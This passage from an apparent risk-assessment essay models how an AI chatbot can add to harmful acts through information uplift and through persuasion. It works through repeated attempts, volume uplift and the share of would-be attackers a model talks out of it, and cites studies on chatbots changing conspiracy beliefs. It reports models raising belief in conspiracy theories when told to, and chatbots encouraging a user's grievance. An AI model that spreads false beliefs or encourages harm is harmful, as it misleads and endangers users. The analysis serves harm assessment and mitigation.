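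Suppose that 1% of users are vulnerable but make up half of the 10,000 exposed people. Exposure gives a vulnerable person a 5% chance of forming the intent and anyone else a 0.05% chance. About 252 people then form the intent, and at c = 0.01 they commit about 2.5 acts. A trial on a representative sample of users, only 1% of them vulnerable, would find an average d of about 1 in 1,000. With that value, the formula gives ten people and 0.1 acts, about 25 times too low. The formula works here if d is the average among people who are actually exposed.

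Uplift also varies from person to person. In Righetti's scenario, 1% of people with a science or engineering degree could make the virus without AI and 11% could with it, a factor of 11. For people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, the share rises from 20% to 40%, a factor of 2. The right value of u is therefore the average uplift among people who intend harm, who may have more or less training than users as a whole.

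Capability can also change intent. Righetti assumes that once AI makes an attack easier, the share of people without a biology doctorate who attempt one would double. The formula leaves out this effect. Murray and colleagues ask experts how much AI would increase the number of attackers. They note that more people might try as success becomes more likely, but they don't model that link.

Other dependencies would make the information part smaller. If every other input stayed fixed, a fivefold uplift would mean five times as many attacks by people with prior intent. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high. This is plausible, since an attacker needs more than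 laboratory skill, and novices are not the only people who could cause an outbreak. A doubling adds harm equal to the baseline, while the formula would add four times the baseline. If the same discount applied to the worked example, information would add 0.1 acts, the same as persuasion, instead of 0.4.

### More than one attempt

The formula also gives each person only one attempt, but people who fail can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the model raises it to 1.4%, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts rises from 9.6% to 13.2%, still a factor of nearly 1.4. Over 200 attempts, it rises from 86.6% to 94.0%, a factor of only 1.09. For very persistent people, the model mostly brings forward a success they would have had anyway. In the example, persuasion would then be slightly the larger of the two parts.

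Hong and colleagues let participants try as often as they liked for eight weeks, so their figure of 1.4 already reflects repeated attempts. An assessor who applied it to each attempt and then multiplied by the number of attempts would count the repetition twice.

A model may also let people make more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the paper by Murray and colleagues, calls this "volume uplift" and separates it from "efficacy uplift", the increase in an attack's chance of success. If the model led each of the 100 people with prior intent in the example to make two attempts instead of one, they would carry out 2.8 acts, compared with one without the model. Information would then add 1.8 acts rather than 0.4. Volume probably matters most in cybercrime, where one person can attack many targets, and least for acts that usually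 end in the attacker's arrest or death.

### People the model talks out of it

So far the model can only cause harm or fail to. It may also dissuade some people who already intend an act. If s is the share of them whom it dissuades, the formula becomes:

N[(p(1 − s) + ed)cu − pc]

With the numbers in the example, this equals 0.54 − 1.4s. The model would cause no net increase in harmful acts if it dissuaded 39% of the people with prior intent, or 12% with the filter in place.

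No study has measured s, but there is good evidence that chatbots can weaken firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence chosen for each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to the notes accompanying the study's data, the dialogues worked even on deeply entrenched beliefs and changed what participants said they intended to do about conspiracy theories.

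The effect seems to come from the facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that it persisted when the AI's persuasive aim was disclosed, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It shrank substantially only when the AI persuaded without factual evidence and arguments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a similar benefit for beliefs more closely linked to violence, since such theories have long fed hatred of Jews.

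A model can also use the same ability to spread false beliefs. Whether AI systems are as good at creating false beliefs as true ones is listed as an open question in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans, who each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 when told to argue for it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, produced similar results.

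In some of the results, truth had an advantage. The model moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. When the model was told to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Whether a model protects people therefore depends a good deal on how its developer and operator have set it up.

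It would be wrong to use 20% as s in the formula, because a 20% fall in average belief does not mean that a fifth of believers changed their minds, let alone that a fifth of would-be attackers gave up. The model in these experiments was also instructed to disagree and had public evidence to draw on, whereas an ordinary chatbot may agree with whatever the user says. Joel's app could have looked up why a famous conspiracy theory is false, but not why his manager had dismissed him. It could still have told him that neither of them had that information, and that a formal complaint might uncover it.

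### What to record for each route

A single total would hide most of this, so an assessor should keep separate records for the two routes.

| | Information | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Results of uplift trials, with the model version, the tools the control group had and the participants' training | How often the model encourages harm in long conversations, how far beliefs and actions change, and how often it dissuades people |
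| Safeguard | The share of uplift that filters remove, including after repeated attempts, and the legitimate requests they block | How the model responds to a growing grievance, and what the provider does once it detects danger |
| Speed of harm | Possibly days after one complete answer, so the safeguard has to work before the user reads it | Often weeks or months, which leaves time to intervene if someone notices |
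| Remaining uncertainty | How many people intend the act, and whether help in a trial carries over to a real attempt | The values of e and d among vulnerable users, and whether the model dissuades more people than it persuades |

The interaction needs its own entry because a safeguard on either route would remove it. In the example without the filter, eliminating all uplift would prevent 0.44 acts and eliminating all persuasion would prevent 0.14. These add up to 0.58, more than the 0.54 acts the model adds, because both figures include the 0.04 acts due to the interaction. A developer who added the two reductions would therefore overstate the harm prevented by 0.04 acts.
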